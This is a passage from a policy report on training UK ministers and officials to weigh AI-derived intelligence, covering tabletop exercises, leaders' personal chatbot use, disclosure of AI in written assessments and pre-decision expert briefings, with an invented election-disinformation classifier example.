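An hour-long session gives officials no practice at changing their minds as evidence changes. A three-hour exercise for about 16 people could give them that practice, with ministers or their deputies, private secretaries and advisers playing their own roles.

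| Round | What happens | What observers look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysts deliver an assessment based on a well-tested classifier, and private secretaries shorten it | Whether the warning about the tool survives, and whether officials act on good evidence |
| 2 | The campaign switches to another language, and testers find that only 15% of the flagged accounts are now hostile, down from 90% | Whether officials reconsider decisions they made in round 1 |
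| 3 | A model suggests that a sanctions vote provoked the campaign, and an adviser reports that a chatbot agrees | Whether anyone asks for evidence of the motive that did not come from AI |

Organisers can also split participants into two rooms to provide the comparison group that the CETaS exercise lacked. Both rooms receive the same intelligence with the same record of accuracy, but organisers tell one that a classifier produced the key finding and the other that human investigators did. If the first room demands more proof, the AI label is probably the reason. Participants should write down their decisions before they talk, because their answers are no longer independent after a discussion. Even then, with eight people per room, the exercise can reveal only a large difference.

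Writing first also helps the least technical people. One participant in the CETaS exercise, who knew little about AI, said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." This is a serious failure in an exercise about decisions, since the person who knows least about AI may be the one who has to take responsibility. Four rules could help:

- Everyone hands in a written decision and one question before the discussion, and the chair reads the questions out without names.
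- The chair invites people with technical backgrounds to speak last.
- A technical expert is present, but only answers questions and does not recommend a decision.
- After each answer from the expert, the chair picks someone by lot to explain it in their own words. If they can't, the expert tries again.

If the organisers draw lots, they don't have to identify the least technical minister in front of colleagues. These rules are suggestions, and no study has tested them on officials. There is some reason to expect them to help, because according to Friedman's review of earlier research, group discussion can suppress unusual views and push members who already agree towards more extreme ones.

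### Leaders who consult chatbots themselves

A leader with a chatbot can get an answer without involving an analyst. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, uses ChatGPT for a "second opinion" on how to run the country (Min, 2025, *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*). In Britain, Peter Kyle consulted ChatGPT on policy when he was technology secretary. The government says that his successor and the AI minister do not personally use chatbots for ministerial business, though their officials use a range of AI tools (Tech.eu, 2026, *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business*).

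A session that covers only "official use" would miss much of the use that matters, because it can be hard to say what counts as official. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has said he uses chatbots for one to two hours a day to structure his thinking. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* reports that when a campaign group asked, his ministry replied that he did not use them in his capacity as minister.

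In the most serious reported case, President Trump is said to have asked Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, in December 2025 how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their leader, Nicolás Maduro. Grok replied that Maduro was an unpopular dictator and that Venezuelans might welcome his capture, according to InternetUA's *Трамп може радитись з ШІ щодо важливих політичних рішень* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of American reporting. Trump ordered the military operation a few weeks later. There is no evidence that the chatbot determined his decision, as The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes. Two senior Democrats have asked the White House to preserve its chatbot records and explain how it protects classified information.

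Leaders may turn to chatbots partly because of how intelligence reaches them. According to NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026), Rebecca Hersman of the Centre for the Governance of AI told a University of Virginia conference that decision-makers frustrated by opaque sources and methods may come to treat their own language models as trusted advisers. If Hersman is right, training leaders is only part of the remedy, and analysts also have to answer follow-up questions quickly and explain as much as they can about their evidence.

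Banning chatbots would be simple but hard to enforce on personal phones, and staff can't check an answthat a leader has concealed. Training should assume that some leaders will use chatbots, and should cover five points.

**Questions put to a chatbot can reveal secrets.** A leader who asks a commercial chatbot how Venezuelans would react to Maduro's capture reveals an interest in capturing him to anyone who can read the logs. Leaders should ask such questions only on systems their security staff have approved.

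**The wording of a question affects the answer.** Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, warns that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them as if they were objective analysis. In the session, the instructor can ask a chatbot why a population would welcome an intervention, and then why it would resist one. If both answers are persuasive, the chatbot has given arguments for both outcomes but no estimate of which is more likely. The example should be fictional or very recent, because a model's training data may include the outcome of an older case.

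Someone has to open the sources a chatbot cites. Bryson (2026) points out in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* that a cited source may not be the material that produced the answer. People can still check whether the source supports the answer, but Bryson adds that this takes resources. AlgorithmWatch's *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, guidelines for politicians, advisers and officials, also calls for more careful checks with proper support. For a minister, that means giving a named member of staff time to do these checks.

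A chatbot's agreement with an assessment may not corroborate it if analysts used a similar model to write the assessment, because both models may make the same mistake.

A leader who consults a chatbot should show the analysts both the question and the reply, and ask what they know that would change the reply. The analysts may have intelligence that the chatbot has never seen. The reply may also include a possibility they missed, in which case they should revise their assessment.

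## Stating AI's role and limits in the written assessment

Decision-makers usually learn about the AI behind a judgement from the written assessment, if they learn about it at all. If analysts do not mention that a figure came from a classifier, a minister is unlikely to ask how often the classifier is wrong. Analysts therefore have to decide whether to mention AI, how much to explain and where in the document to do so.

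### When to mention AI

A simple test is to ask whether the judgement, its likelihood term or the decision would change without the AI output and everything that follows from it. If so, the reader should know about the output. Otherwise, a note in the audit trail is enough.

Analysts should apply the test to each judgement separately. Suppose an assessment concludes that a hostile state is using social media accounts to spread a false polling date. Two agents reported the campaign before anyone ran the classifier, so this judgement would hold without AI. The assessment also estimates that the campaign has about 900 accounts, but that figure depends on the classifier. A line at the end saying that AI contributed to the report would not show the reader which judgement depends on it.

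The test can miss the effect of a filter. The judgement "We have seen no sign of preparations for sabotage" contains no AI output to remove, but if software chose which intercepts the analysts read, the judgement depends on how many relevant ones the software discarded. Analysts should treat any judgement based on an absence of evidence as dependent on the filter.

A stricter rule would be to disclose every use of AI. The best argument for it is that analysts can't foresee every decision a reader will make. The number of accounts may be background for the foreign secretary but decisive for an official who has to ask platforms to suspend them. A threshold also gives analysts an excuse to leave out a tool they would find awkward to disclose, whereas a rule with no exceptions is easy to check.

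If analysts labelled every use of transcription, translation and search software, nearly every report would carry a label and readers would stop noticing it. Readers could also wrongly take a missing label to mean that no AI was used. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024), written by a US government intelligence analyst during a fellowship at Harvard, points out that analysts may not know when AI helped to produce the findings they work from. Disclosing the use of AI can also reveal a secret capability.

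The label may also lead readers to give the finding more or less weight, and it is hard to predict which. Details about a tool could make readers overrate it, yet the officials in the exercise by Hughes and colleagues were unusually wary of AI material.

A workable compromise is to record every known use of AI in the audit trail, tell readers about the uses that the assessment's conclusions depend on, and always state the AI's limits alongside them. When a conclusion depends on AI output, saying only that AI was used is a poor option, because it alerts readers to a possible problem without helping them judge how serious it is.

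### What a label does to readers

The best experiment on bare labels involved the American public, not officials. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 people a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

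The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the label made no significant difference. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the effect by an estimated 0.1 points, with a plausible range from 1.7 points less persuasive to 2.0 points more. Participants also judged the message about equally accurate whichever label they saw. About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so they had not simply overlooked it. Older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one, by about three points, although the paper's abstract says the results held across ages.

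This result offers some reassurance to analysts who fear that the word "AI" will make readers dismiss a sound finding, but it also means that the word alone may not make anyone more careful. The experiment could not show whether a label helps people reject bad material, because the researchers had corrected the messages' factual errors. If the AI label had made the messages less persuasive, readers would have been discounting accurate text.

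The result may not apply to ministers. The researchers deliberately chose topics on which few people had firm views, and they collected the data in July 2024, when the public had less experience of AI. A minister reading about a hostile state also has more at stake than someone taking an online survey about college sport. The British officials' wariness suggests that government readers respond differently, so an agency that wants to know how its own readers respond will have to test them.

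### What the official rules require

American rules are closer to requiring disclosure above a threshold of AI use than to requiring it in every case. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires agencies to tell recipients, for example through a watermark, when AI has "produced or substantially influenced" intelligence data. Agencies may withhold the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods.

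A model that polishes every sentence of a report has "substantially influenced" the text but may not have affected any judgement. By contrast, a single classifier score that takes up half a line may be the only reason for the main conclusion. The rule is probably most useful earlier in the process, where a notice from the collecting agency would give all-source analysts the information that McMahon feared they would lack.

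Most of the directive, including the duty to notify, does not apply to unmodified AI that anyone can use for free, provided the agency uses it lawfully and on the same terms as the public. An analyst who summarises press reports with a free chatbot may therefore have no duty under the directive to tell anyone, even if nobody has tested the chatbot for that task.

A separate standard, ICS 206-01, which ODNI issued in December 2024, covers citations for publicly and commercially available information. Federal News Network reports that the standard explains how to cite classification models and generative AI, and quotes a trainer who says it also applies to all-source analysis. According to Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT*, the standard treats AI tools as sources, so a citation should include details such as the model's version, training data, accuracy rate and confidence threshold (the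 score above which the tool flags something). These details are useful, but an accuracy rate can badly mislead when the target is rare.

McMahon argued that Directive 203, which requires analysts to describe their methodologies, already allows for a note on AI. He also proposed adding a requirement that analysts who use generative AI rely on their own judgement and be able to explain their reasoning. In July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' list of directives still showed the January 2015 version. That suggests ODNI has not adopted the proposal, though the list omits a minor amendment from 2022. The AI directive remained in force in April 2026, when ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* described the office's policies as under review.

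Britain has no equivalent public rule. The PHIA page on uncertainty showed no updates between March 2025 and June 2026, so the public guidance still leaves the choice to analysts.

### Reducing many measures to one rating

Hughes and colleagues propose a way to simplify technical information as it moves towards the minister. They call it dimensionality reduction, and it has four steps:

1. Analysts receive several technical measures, such as error rates and precision and recall at different thresholds, along with the origin of the model and its training data.
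2. They reduce these to two qualities: the model's accuracy and its consistency over time.
3. They combine the two into one "statistical confidence" rating for the model's outputs.
4. They use that rating when they choose a Probability Yardstick term and write the analytical confidence statement.

A single rating is attractive because a minister can't weigh eight measures before a meeting. Analysts already condense what they know about human sources in a similar way. But the scheme gives no formula for combining the measures, and the study did not test whether two analysts with the same figures would reach the same rating.

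Two analysts might well rate the same tool differently. The hostile-accounts classifier labels 95% of all accounts correctly, but only 15% of the accounts it flags are hostile, so one analyst could call its accuracy high and another could call it low. Consistency is no easier to rate. Suppose the tool performed steadily for three years, and last week the campaign started posting in a new language. Its historic consistency would be excellent, but nobody would know whether it still worked.

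Combining the two qualities also hides what the reader should do about them. All three of these invented tools could receive a rating of "Low":

| What testers know | What the reader should do |
|---|---|
| Last week, 15% of the tool's flags were right | Have someone investigate each account before acting against it |
| A year ago, 90% of its flags were right, but nobody has tested it on the campaign's new language | Ask for a new test |
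| Last week, 90% of its flags were right, but it missed four hostile accounts in five | Give weight to a flag, but don't assume that other accounts are innocent |

The rating also affects both the likelihood term and the confidence statement, which PHIA keeps separate. Analysts can use a precision of 15%, measured on current material, to judge how likely a flagged account is to be hostile. The untested language weakens the basis for that figure, so it belongs in the confidence statement. If analysts merge the two facts into one rating and use it twice, they may lower both the likelihood and the confidence for the same reason.

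The scheme's last step could restore much of the lost information, since a confidence statement must identify the specific source and effect of the remaining doubt. Analysts could skip the combined rating and put the important facts in that statement. They can also keep counts, such as "we checked 200 accounts and 30 were hostile", which don't risk making a judgement look too precise as a percentage can. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an opinion article, goes further, arguing for replacing verbal estimates with calibrated probabilities. Such probabilities would suit a classifier with a long record of scored results better than a judgement about a foreign leader's intentions.

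### Three layers of detail

Hughes and colleagues recommend a layered report, because the officials in their exercise differed so much in technical knowledge. A layered report on an AI-enriched judgement could have these parts:

- **The judgement**, in language that any reader can follow, with any limit that could change the decision.
- **A short statement of limits** on the same page. It identifies which judgement depends on AI, how often the tool is right on this kind of material, what nobody has tested and what would reduce the doubt.
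- **A technical annex on request**, with the model's version and settings, the origin of its training data, and the size, date and results of the tests. For generative AI, it should include the prompt.

US agencies already divide information about sources in a similar way. *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Intelligence Community Directive 206) separates the formal citation from the source descriptor, which should appear in the main text and cover the qualities of the source that matter to a particular judgement. Analysts who substantially change a descriptor that came with an intelligence report must indicate the change and give a reason. The same rule would suit AI tools, because it would stop "tested only on trawlers" from being shortened to "tested" before the assessment reaches the minister.

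Few people will ask for an annex that is available only on request, so it should never contain the only mention of a limit that could change the decision. The team that runs the tool should write the annex before the assessment goes out, since an analyst may not be able to reconstruct the settings an hour before a meeting. The agency also needs to keep the evidence, because social media posts disappear quickly and the version of the model that classified them can too. According to Pangea Research, the American citation standard requires agencies to preserve, for at least a year, rapidly changing sources that shaped a product's conclusions.

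### One finding, written badly and well

Here is a poor report of the classifier's result. The details in both versions are invented.

> AI analysis has identified a network of 5,850 accounts controlled by a hostile state. The tool is 95% accurate, and a second AI model supports the finding. The network is highly likely to disrupt the election. Statistical confidence is moderate.

A better version is longer, but a minister could still read it in under a minute:

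> A hostile state is almost certainly using covert social media accounts to spread a false polling date. Two agents reported the campaign, and payment records link 40 accounts to a contractor that works for the state. This judgement does not depend on AI, and our confidence in it is High. We estimate that the campaign had about 900 accounts on 3 May, not counting any we missed, though the true figure could be anywhere from 600 to 1,200. The estimate depends on an AI classifier that flagged 5,850 accounts. We investigated 200 of these at random and found 30 hostile. Most flagged accounts are therefore innocent, and a flag alone does not justify suspending an account. We have Low confidence in the estimate as a guide to the campaign's size today, because on 10 May the campaign began posting in a second language, and nobody has tested the classifier on that language. Investigating another 200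 accounts would take four days. A technical annex is available on request.

| Poor version | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "AI analysis has identified a network" | Starts with the agents and payment records | The state's involvement does not depend on the classifier |
| "5,850 accounts" | About 900, with a range | 5,850 is the number of flags, and about 85% of them are wrong |
| "95% accurate" | 30 hostile accounts out of 200 | The 95% consists mostly of innocent accounts that the tool correctly ignored |
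| "A second AI model supports the finding" | Removed | The second model may make the same mistakes as the first |
| "Highly likely" to "disrupt the election" | Removed | Classifying accounts gives no evidence of their effect on an election |
| "Statistical confidence: Moderate" | A separate rating for each judgement, with the reason for the low one | The reader can see what is uncertain and how long it would take to find out more |
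| No mention of what to do | A warning against suspending accounts on a flag alone | This is the most likely misuse of the list |

The warning about suspensions is in the same paragraph as the estimate so that a private secretary who shortens the report is less likely to separate them.

### One account or the whole campaign

The poor version confuses the chance that a particular flagged account is hostile with the chance that the hostile campaign exists. If the analyst knows nothing else about an account, the chance that it is hostile is about 15%, which is "highly unlikely" on the Probability Yardstick. The existence of the campaign is close to certain. An analyst who wrote "it is highly unlikely that the flagged accounts are hostile" would be using the correct term for one account, but a reader could easily conclude that there was no campaign.

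The tool flagged 5,850 of 100,000 accounts, which is weak evidence of a campaign. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would flag 5,000 even if every account were innocent, and with a rate of 5.85% it would flag 5,850.

The investigation of 200 accounts is much stronger evidence. If all 200 were innocent and investigators wrongly judged one innocent account in 50 to be hostile, they would report about four hostile accounts, and reporting 30 would be practically impossible. So hostile accounts almost certainly exist, even though most of the flagged ones are innocent. The investigation alone doesn't show that the 30 belong to the same campaign or that a state controls them. The analyst needs the agents' reports and the payment records to show that.

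### How readers understand uncertainty

Even a careful statement may mean different things to different readers. There is little research on how analysts interpret statements of uncertainty that AI models generate. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) proposes a study of this at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The researchers plan to interview analysts at four national laboratories, show them outputs from foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots) that express uncertainty in different ways, and ask how they interpret each one. In July 2025 they were still awaiting ethical approval and had no results. The interviews should show which formats analysts prefer, but those formats may not lead to better decisions.

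Their review of earlier work cites a 2025 study by Dhami, Witt and De Werd, in which intelligence analysts were slightly more sensitive to differences in probability when they read words than when they saw graphics, but interpreted every format inconsistently. Other research suggests that people benefit more from learning why a system is uncertain than from learning only that it is. That supports naming the untested language in the confidence statement instead of writing only "Low". The review also cites evidence that certificates make novices trust AI more, while experts may dismiss them as marketing. So if Britain introduces the accreditation that Hughes and colleagues recommend, an assessment should state what the accreditors tested as well as that the tool passed.

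Analysts also need to watch for wording that comes from a model. If a model's summary contains "it is likely that", the phrase looks like a Yardstick term even though no analyst has made that judgement. Descriptive words can cause a similar problem. In an example from McMahon, a surveillance report records that a suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and then pulled over. A model might summarise this as driving "evasively", which is an interpretation. The analyst should restore the facts and then decide whether they justify the interpretation.

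An agency can check its wording with little effort. Before publishing an important assessment, the analyst can give the draft to five colleagues who have not worked on it and ask how likely it is that one flagged account is hostile and how likely it is that the campaign exists. If their answers to the first question range from 10% to 90%, the analyst should rewrite the passage, even if it follows the standards.

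## Briefing decision-makers before a high-stakes decision

Ministers who have read a written assessment may still want to ask an expert how far they can rely on the AI used to produce it, particularly if their decision would be hard to reverse. A briefing just before they decide gives them a few minutes to do so.

### What CETaS proposed

The idea of briefing decision-makers beforehand came from the officials in the CETaS exercise. One told Hughes and colleagues that they could not make a policy decision from the AI material "without prior expert discussion and assurance about the model". The officials wanted expert briefings before such meetings, and also regarded the technical expert in the room as essential.

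Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend short, optional briefings immediately before high-stakes meetings that rely heavily on AI-enriched intelligence. An expert would explain the key technical details and limitations, and decision-makers could consider the confidence ratings before the discussion. The JIO would coordinate the briefings with the National Security Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team that supports ministers on national security. The experts would come from scientific advisory councils and the network of chief scientific advisers, the senior scientists most departments employ.

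Hughes and colleagues did not test such a briefing, so the proposal rests on what participants in one exercise said they wanted. They left the question of when to offer one to future guidance, and did not specify how long it should last or what anyone should record. The closest existing example is the system that brings scientific advice to ministers in an emergency.

### How scientific advice reaches ministers in an emergency

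In a serious emergency, British ministers meet in COBR, the crisis committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) gives them a single, coordinated account of the science. According to *The Amber Book*, the UK government's guide to managing crises, SAGE typically meets before COBR, and the Government Chief Scientific Adviser then represents SAGE at the COBR meeting.

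The UK government's *SAGE Guidance* (2024) expects SAGE's representative to explain the full range of its members' views, including those from other specialities. Ministers will probably need to know how far the experts agree, why they differ, and how uncertain they are and why. The government's chief scientific adviser also often advises the prime minister directly, according to the Institute for Government. During the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, David King, who then held the post, met the prime minister at least once a day for six weeks.

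AI-enriched intelligence fits awkwardly into this system. SAGE does not coordinate information from the intelligence agencies, and the JIO, which coordinates intelligence assessments, is not a scientific body. An expert who explains a classifier's error rate is giving technical advice about intelligence, so it is unclear who should send that expert to the meeting. The SAGE guidance partly addresses this by allowing for a separate group of security-cleared experts whose conclusions stay unpublished. The CETaS proposal goes further: scientists would give the briefings, and the JIO would help organise them.

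The UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) met 105 times about the pandemic between January 2020 and February 2022. The second report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), concludes that giving ministers one agreed view was effective on balance. Sir Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, told the inquiry that non-scientists who received several opinions would ask their advisers which one to believe, and would then be deciding on one person's view.

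The drawback of agreement, though, was that SAGE's minutes left out minority opinions and only occasionally gave a confidence rating. The two most senior advisers described the range of opinion to ministers aloud, but this helped only people who were present or could get an account of what they said. SAGE's members also seldom learned what ministers had done with their advice, which one member said "often appeared to disappear into a black hole".

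This evidence is testimony about one very long emergency, and nobody compared ministers who had received briefings with ministers who had not. From the end of May 2020, SAGE routinely published its minutes and papers, so outside scientists could look for mistakes. Outsiders can't examine a secret classifier, so somebody inside government has to challenge the briefing. The COBR Unit in the Cabinet Office already has a red team for emerging risks, and it could supply that person.

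### When to brief, and who should be there

A briefing is worth giving if an error in the AI output could change what ministers choose, and if the wrong choice would do serious harm that is hard to undo. The JIO and the National Security Secretariat should apply this test together when they plan the meeting, because the JIO knows which judgements depend on AI and the Secretariat knows which options ministers will consider.

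The UK government's crisis guide recommends activating COBR when in doubt and standing it down later if necessary. The same approach would suit preparing briefings, since cancelling one wastes only a few hours of an expert's time. It would work poorly for giving them, because ministers who sit through several unnecessary briefings may stop listening.

The briefer also needs to know the options in advance. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist, told the inquiry that in early March 2020 modellers had spent too little time on lockdowns because they did not know whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. If the people who tested the hostile-accounts classifier are not told that suspending accounts is one of the ministers' options, they may prepare to explain the total number of hostile accounts and have nothing useful to say about the list of flagged accounts.

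Choosing who gives the briefing is harder, because a chief scientific adviser who is used to explaining evidence to ministers may never have seen the tool, while the person who tested it and knows where it fails may never have spoken to a minister. It makes sense for the adviser to present, the tester to answer detailed questions, and the analyst who wrote the assessment to explain the rest of the intelligence. If the testers disagree, the adviser should give the main view and then explain who disagrees and why.

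The SAGE guidance tells organisers to choose "the most appropriate, rather than the most accessible experts". For a secret tool, they can do this at short notice only if they already have a list of security-cleared people who understand it.

Everyone who will take part in the decision should attend the briefing. A minister who cannot come to COBR may, with the chair's agreement, send a junior minister who has authority to make binding decisions. The junior minister then needs the briefing. Private secretaries should come too, because they will follow up any question the briefer can't answer.

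Ten minutes is a reasonable length for the briefing, though nobody has tested it against five or thirty. Holding it immediately before the decision may help ministers remember it. In May 2020, Sir Patrick Vallance, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, wrote in his notes that Boris Johnson was still confused about the different types of Covid test: "he holds it in his head for a session and then it goes". But a minister who learns at 9.50 that nobody has tested a tool on the relevant language can't get a test done by 10.00. When time permits, ministers should receive the main points on one page the day before, so that they have time to get any missing evidence.

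COBR's secretariat takes minutes of the main points and conclusions but does not circulate them to attendees. The briefing therefore needs a one-page record of its own. It should include the tool's version, the figures the briefer gave, any disagreement among the experts, who attended, and who will answer each outstanding question and by when. Absent ministers should get a copy. The secretariat should also tell the briefer and the testers what ministers decided, which would spare them the guesswork SAGE's members complained of.

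### Ten minutes on the hostile accounts

In this invented example, cabinet ministers meet on 13 May, eight days before a general election. A hostile state has been using covert social media accounts to spread a false polling date. Ministers must decide whether to ask the platforms to suspend all 5,850 accounts that a classifier has flagged. The briefer spends about a minute on each of seven points and leaves three minutes for questions.

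| Point | What the briefer could say |
|---|---|
| The decision, and the claim it rests on | "You are deciding whether to have 5,850 accounts suspended. The case for doing so rests on the claim that they belong to a hostile state." |
| What the AI did | "A classifier searched 100,000 accounts and flagged those that resemble known hostile ones. It did not find out who runs them." |
| How it performed on comparable cases | "This month, investigators checked 200 of the flagged accounts at random. They found 30 hostile accounts and 170 innocent ones." |
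| The likeliest way it is wrong here | "It flags genuine supporters who copy each other's posts. It may also be missing hostile accounts, because the campaign began using a second language on 10 May and nobody has tested the tool on it." |
| What independent evidence agrees | "Two agents reported the campaign, and payment records link 40 accounts to a contractor that works for the state. Neither source tells us who runs the rest." |
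| Whether the judgement survives without the AI | "We would still say that the state is behind the campaign. We would have no list of 5,850 accounts." |
| What would change the briefer's mind | "In two days, we could investigate a random 100 of the 500 accounts with the highest scores. If about 90 proved hostile, I would withdraw my warning about those 500." |

The question of whether the judgement would still hold without AI comes late in the briefing because the answer depends on the independent evidence. If the briefer has only one minute, they should answer that question first and then describe the most likely error.

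Ministers will ask questions that are not on the list, and some of them will concern policy as much as the tool:

| Question | A good answer |
|---|---|
| "I read that it was 95% accurate. Now you say 15%?" | "Both figures are right. Nearly all the accounts are innocent, and it correctly ignores most of those. Among the accounts it flags, only about 15 in 100 are hostile." |
| "How many voters would we silence?" | "About 5,000, if every innocent account belongs to one voter. We don't know how many do." |
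| "How much of the campaign would we stop?" | "About 900 accounts, on our estimate for 3 May. We can't say what share that is, because we don't know how many the tool missed." |
| "Did they change language to fool the tool?" | "Possibly. We have no evidence either way. We will tell your office by six this evening whether the agents have heard anything." |
| "What can we do while we wait?" | "You could correct the polling date publicly today. You could also ask the platforms to act on the accounts that people have confirmed, which number between 40 and 70. Neither step needs the classifier to be right." |
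| "What would you do?" | "The evidence supports action against the confirmed accounts. Whether stopping about 900 hostile accounts is worth suspending 5,000 innocent ones is for you to decide." |

The total ranges from 40 to 70 because some or all of the 30 accounts that investigators found may also be among the 40 in the payment records. A briefer should work out such details beforehand, since ministers may lose confidence in the rest of the briefing if the briefer hesitates over a simple total.

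The last two answers come close to policy advice. Hallett suggests that scientific advisers should give ministers a menu of options and leave the choice to them, and Vallance likewise says that "science advisers advise and ministers decide." The same division of roles would work in these briefings.

Given these answers, ministers could reasonably correct the date, have the confirmed accounts suspended and order the two-day check, which would still leave six days before the vote. The briefing should also support action when the evidence is strong. If investigators had found 180 hostile accounts in their sample of 200, the briefer would need to tell ministers plainly that the list was good, because ministers learn little from a briefer who sounds equally worried in both cases.

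### How a briefing can go wrong

An optional briefing may miss the people who need it most. Rebecca Hersman said at the conference NSDPI reported on that she did not think many policymakers understood or cared about how tradecraft works. Ministers who don't care have little reason to arrive ten minutes early, and those who worry about looking ignorant have a reason to stay away. The simplest remedy is to make the briefing the first item on the agenda, so that everyone making the decision hears it. For twelve ministers, a ten-minute briefing takes two hours of ministerial time in total, some of it spent briefing people who already know the answers.

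A compulsory briefing could also become a formality. The UK government (2026) gave a similar reason for declining to legally require assessments of how policies affect children's rights. It feared they could turn into "a mechanical recitation of points". That argument is weaker for a briefing held only when a serious decision depends on AI. If the secretariat keeps to a strict test, ministers may hear only a few briefings a year, each about a different problem.

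Spending ten minutes on a classifier could also make ministers think it is the most important evidence, or the least reliable, because they hear about its faults and not those of other sources. The two agents in the example might both have heard about the campaign from the same person, and ministers who question only the AI would never find out. The analyst should therefore open by ranking all the evidence by how much the judgement depends on it, and should also explain the main weakness of the most important human source. This takes more preparation, and either lengthens the briefing by a few minutes or leaves less time to discuss the AI. It also fits the UK government's SAGE guidance, which calls it good practice not to base a decision on a single strand of evidence.

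The person briefing ministers on an AI system may have built it and want them to use it. Northern Ireland's chief medical officer was in a loosely similar position during the pandemic, advising ministers while holding policy and operational responsibilities in the health department. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that it almost seemed as if he was trying to wear "two hats". The inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, recommends making the post independent and removing its managerial duties.

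Someone who neither built nor bought the AI tool should give the briefing, while a developer waits outside to answer factual questions. The agency has to fund this well before any crisis, because an independent tester needs security clearance and time to learn the tool. For the most secret systems, there may be no such person. In that case, the briefer should say at the start that they had a role in building or buying the tool, and the COBR Unit's red team could prepare two or three hostile questions.

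A crisis may leave no time for any of this, though COBR's indicative schedule does leave some. From the second day of a crisis, officials meet three hours after the secretariat first gathers, and ministers meet four hours after that. If the officials notice at their meeting that a decision depends on AI, an expert has up to four hours to prepare. Other decisions are made faster. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that policymakers often decide before intelligence can reach them through the usual channels, and reports that some AI-generated products already go to senior American policymakers with minimal human involvement.

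Agencies should write most of the briefing in advance, as the SAGE guidance suggests for general scientific briefings. Each tool that could matter in a crisis would have a dated page covering what it does, its latest test results and its known faults. On the day, the briefer would add what is different about this case and whether the judgement would hold without the tool. COBR's secretariat can already attach a cover sheet to an inadequate paper to highlight the main issues for ministers, and those two points would fit on it. Updating pages for 30 tools four times a year, at half a day each, would take an agency 60 working days a year. An out-of-date page could be worse than none, so the secretariat should reject any that predates the current version of the tool.

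Sometimes there will not be time even for that. Ministers should then prefer reversible steps, if any would meet the threat. Always waiting for a briefing would be a mistake, because a well-tested tool's warning may be correct and the event less than an hour away.

The hardest failure to prevent is when a minister who has already decided uses the briefing as cover. Ministers or officials used some version of "following the science" at 15 of the UK government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Alex Thomas, an expert witness to the Covid-19 inquiry, said that decision-makers used the phrase as a "shield" to hide their own part in unpopular decisions. This could later hurt scientists, as it did in autumn 2020, when the government used worst-case scenarios to argue publicly for a second lockdown. The modellers had not meant the scenarios as predictions, but newspapers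 and politicians criticised the modellers when events turned out differently.

Ministers could use a briefing on AI to defend whichever choice they already prefer. Those who want to suspend the accounts could announce that experts had examined the system, without saying what the experts found. Those who would rather not confront the hostile state could cite the classifier's weaknesses, even though the evidence against the state does not depend on the classifier.

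One remedy is for the chair to stop the briefing before the performance figures and ask how many innocent accounts ministers would accept suspending for each hostile one. If they say one, and then hear that the real figure is five or six, they will find it harder to claim that the evidence supports suspension. They could still change their minds, but the change and the reason for it would be on record. Few ministers will want the political risk of committing to a number, and one chosen in thirty seconds may be a bad one. Recording a refusal to answer would also be useful, because it would show that ministers had set no standard for the evidence to meet.

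### Whether briefings should eventually lapse

Hughes and colleagues expect that briefings may become unnecessary as decision-makers get used to AI-enriched intelligence and want less assurance. This is reasonable in the long run. Ministers use satellite photographs without a briefing on optics each time, and continuing the AI briefings indefinitely would take time and attention that other evidence may need more. If an accreditation scheme were in place and analysts had learned to state a tool's limits clearly, the written assessment might often be enough.

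The amount of assurance ministers want is a poor guide to how much they need. A minister who has used a classifier's output for three years without noticing a problem would feel equally comfortable whether the tool was good or had made mistakes that nobody traced back to it.

Familiarity does not reliably bring understanding either. Vallance's notes record Johnson struggling with types of test in May 2020, relative and absolute risk in June, and doubling times in July, after months of almost constant exposure to such ideas. These are one adviser's private remarks about one prime minister, but the inquiry also heard of a wider problem. Scientists wrote explanatory papers for ministers and answered questions at meetings, yet Hallett found that misunderstandings of modelling persisted throughout the pandemic. In particular, ministers kept confusing scenarios, which explore what would happen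 under certain conditions, with forecasts of what will happen.

A better rule would be to end briefings for one tool and one kind of decision at a time, based on the tool's record. The secretariat could stop offering them when independent testers have recently tested the tool on the current material, its error rate is within a limit that the decision-makers' offices have agreed, and ministers have learned nothing important from several briefings in a row that wasn't in the written assessment. Any minister could still ask for a briefing.

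The secretariat should restart the briefings when the supplier changes the model, when the target changes its behaviour or when ministers want to use the output for a more serious purpose. In the election example, the campaign's switch to a second language on 10 May would be reason enough, even if the same ministers had relied on the classifier without trouble for five years.

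## Checking whether reliance tracks reliability

An agency can safely end briefings on a tool, or shorten a course, only if it has kept evidence that people rely on the tool appropriately. But it is most likely to have figures on how many people attended the course, how much they liked it and how much it raised their trust in AI.

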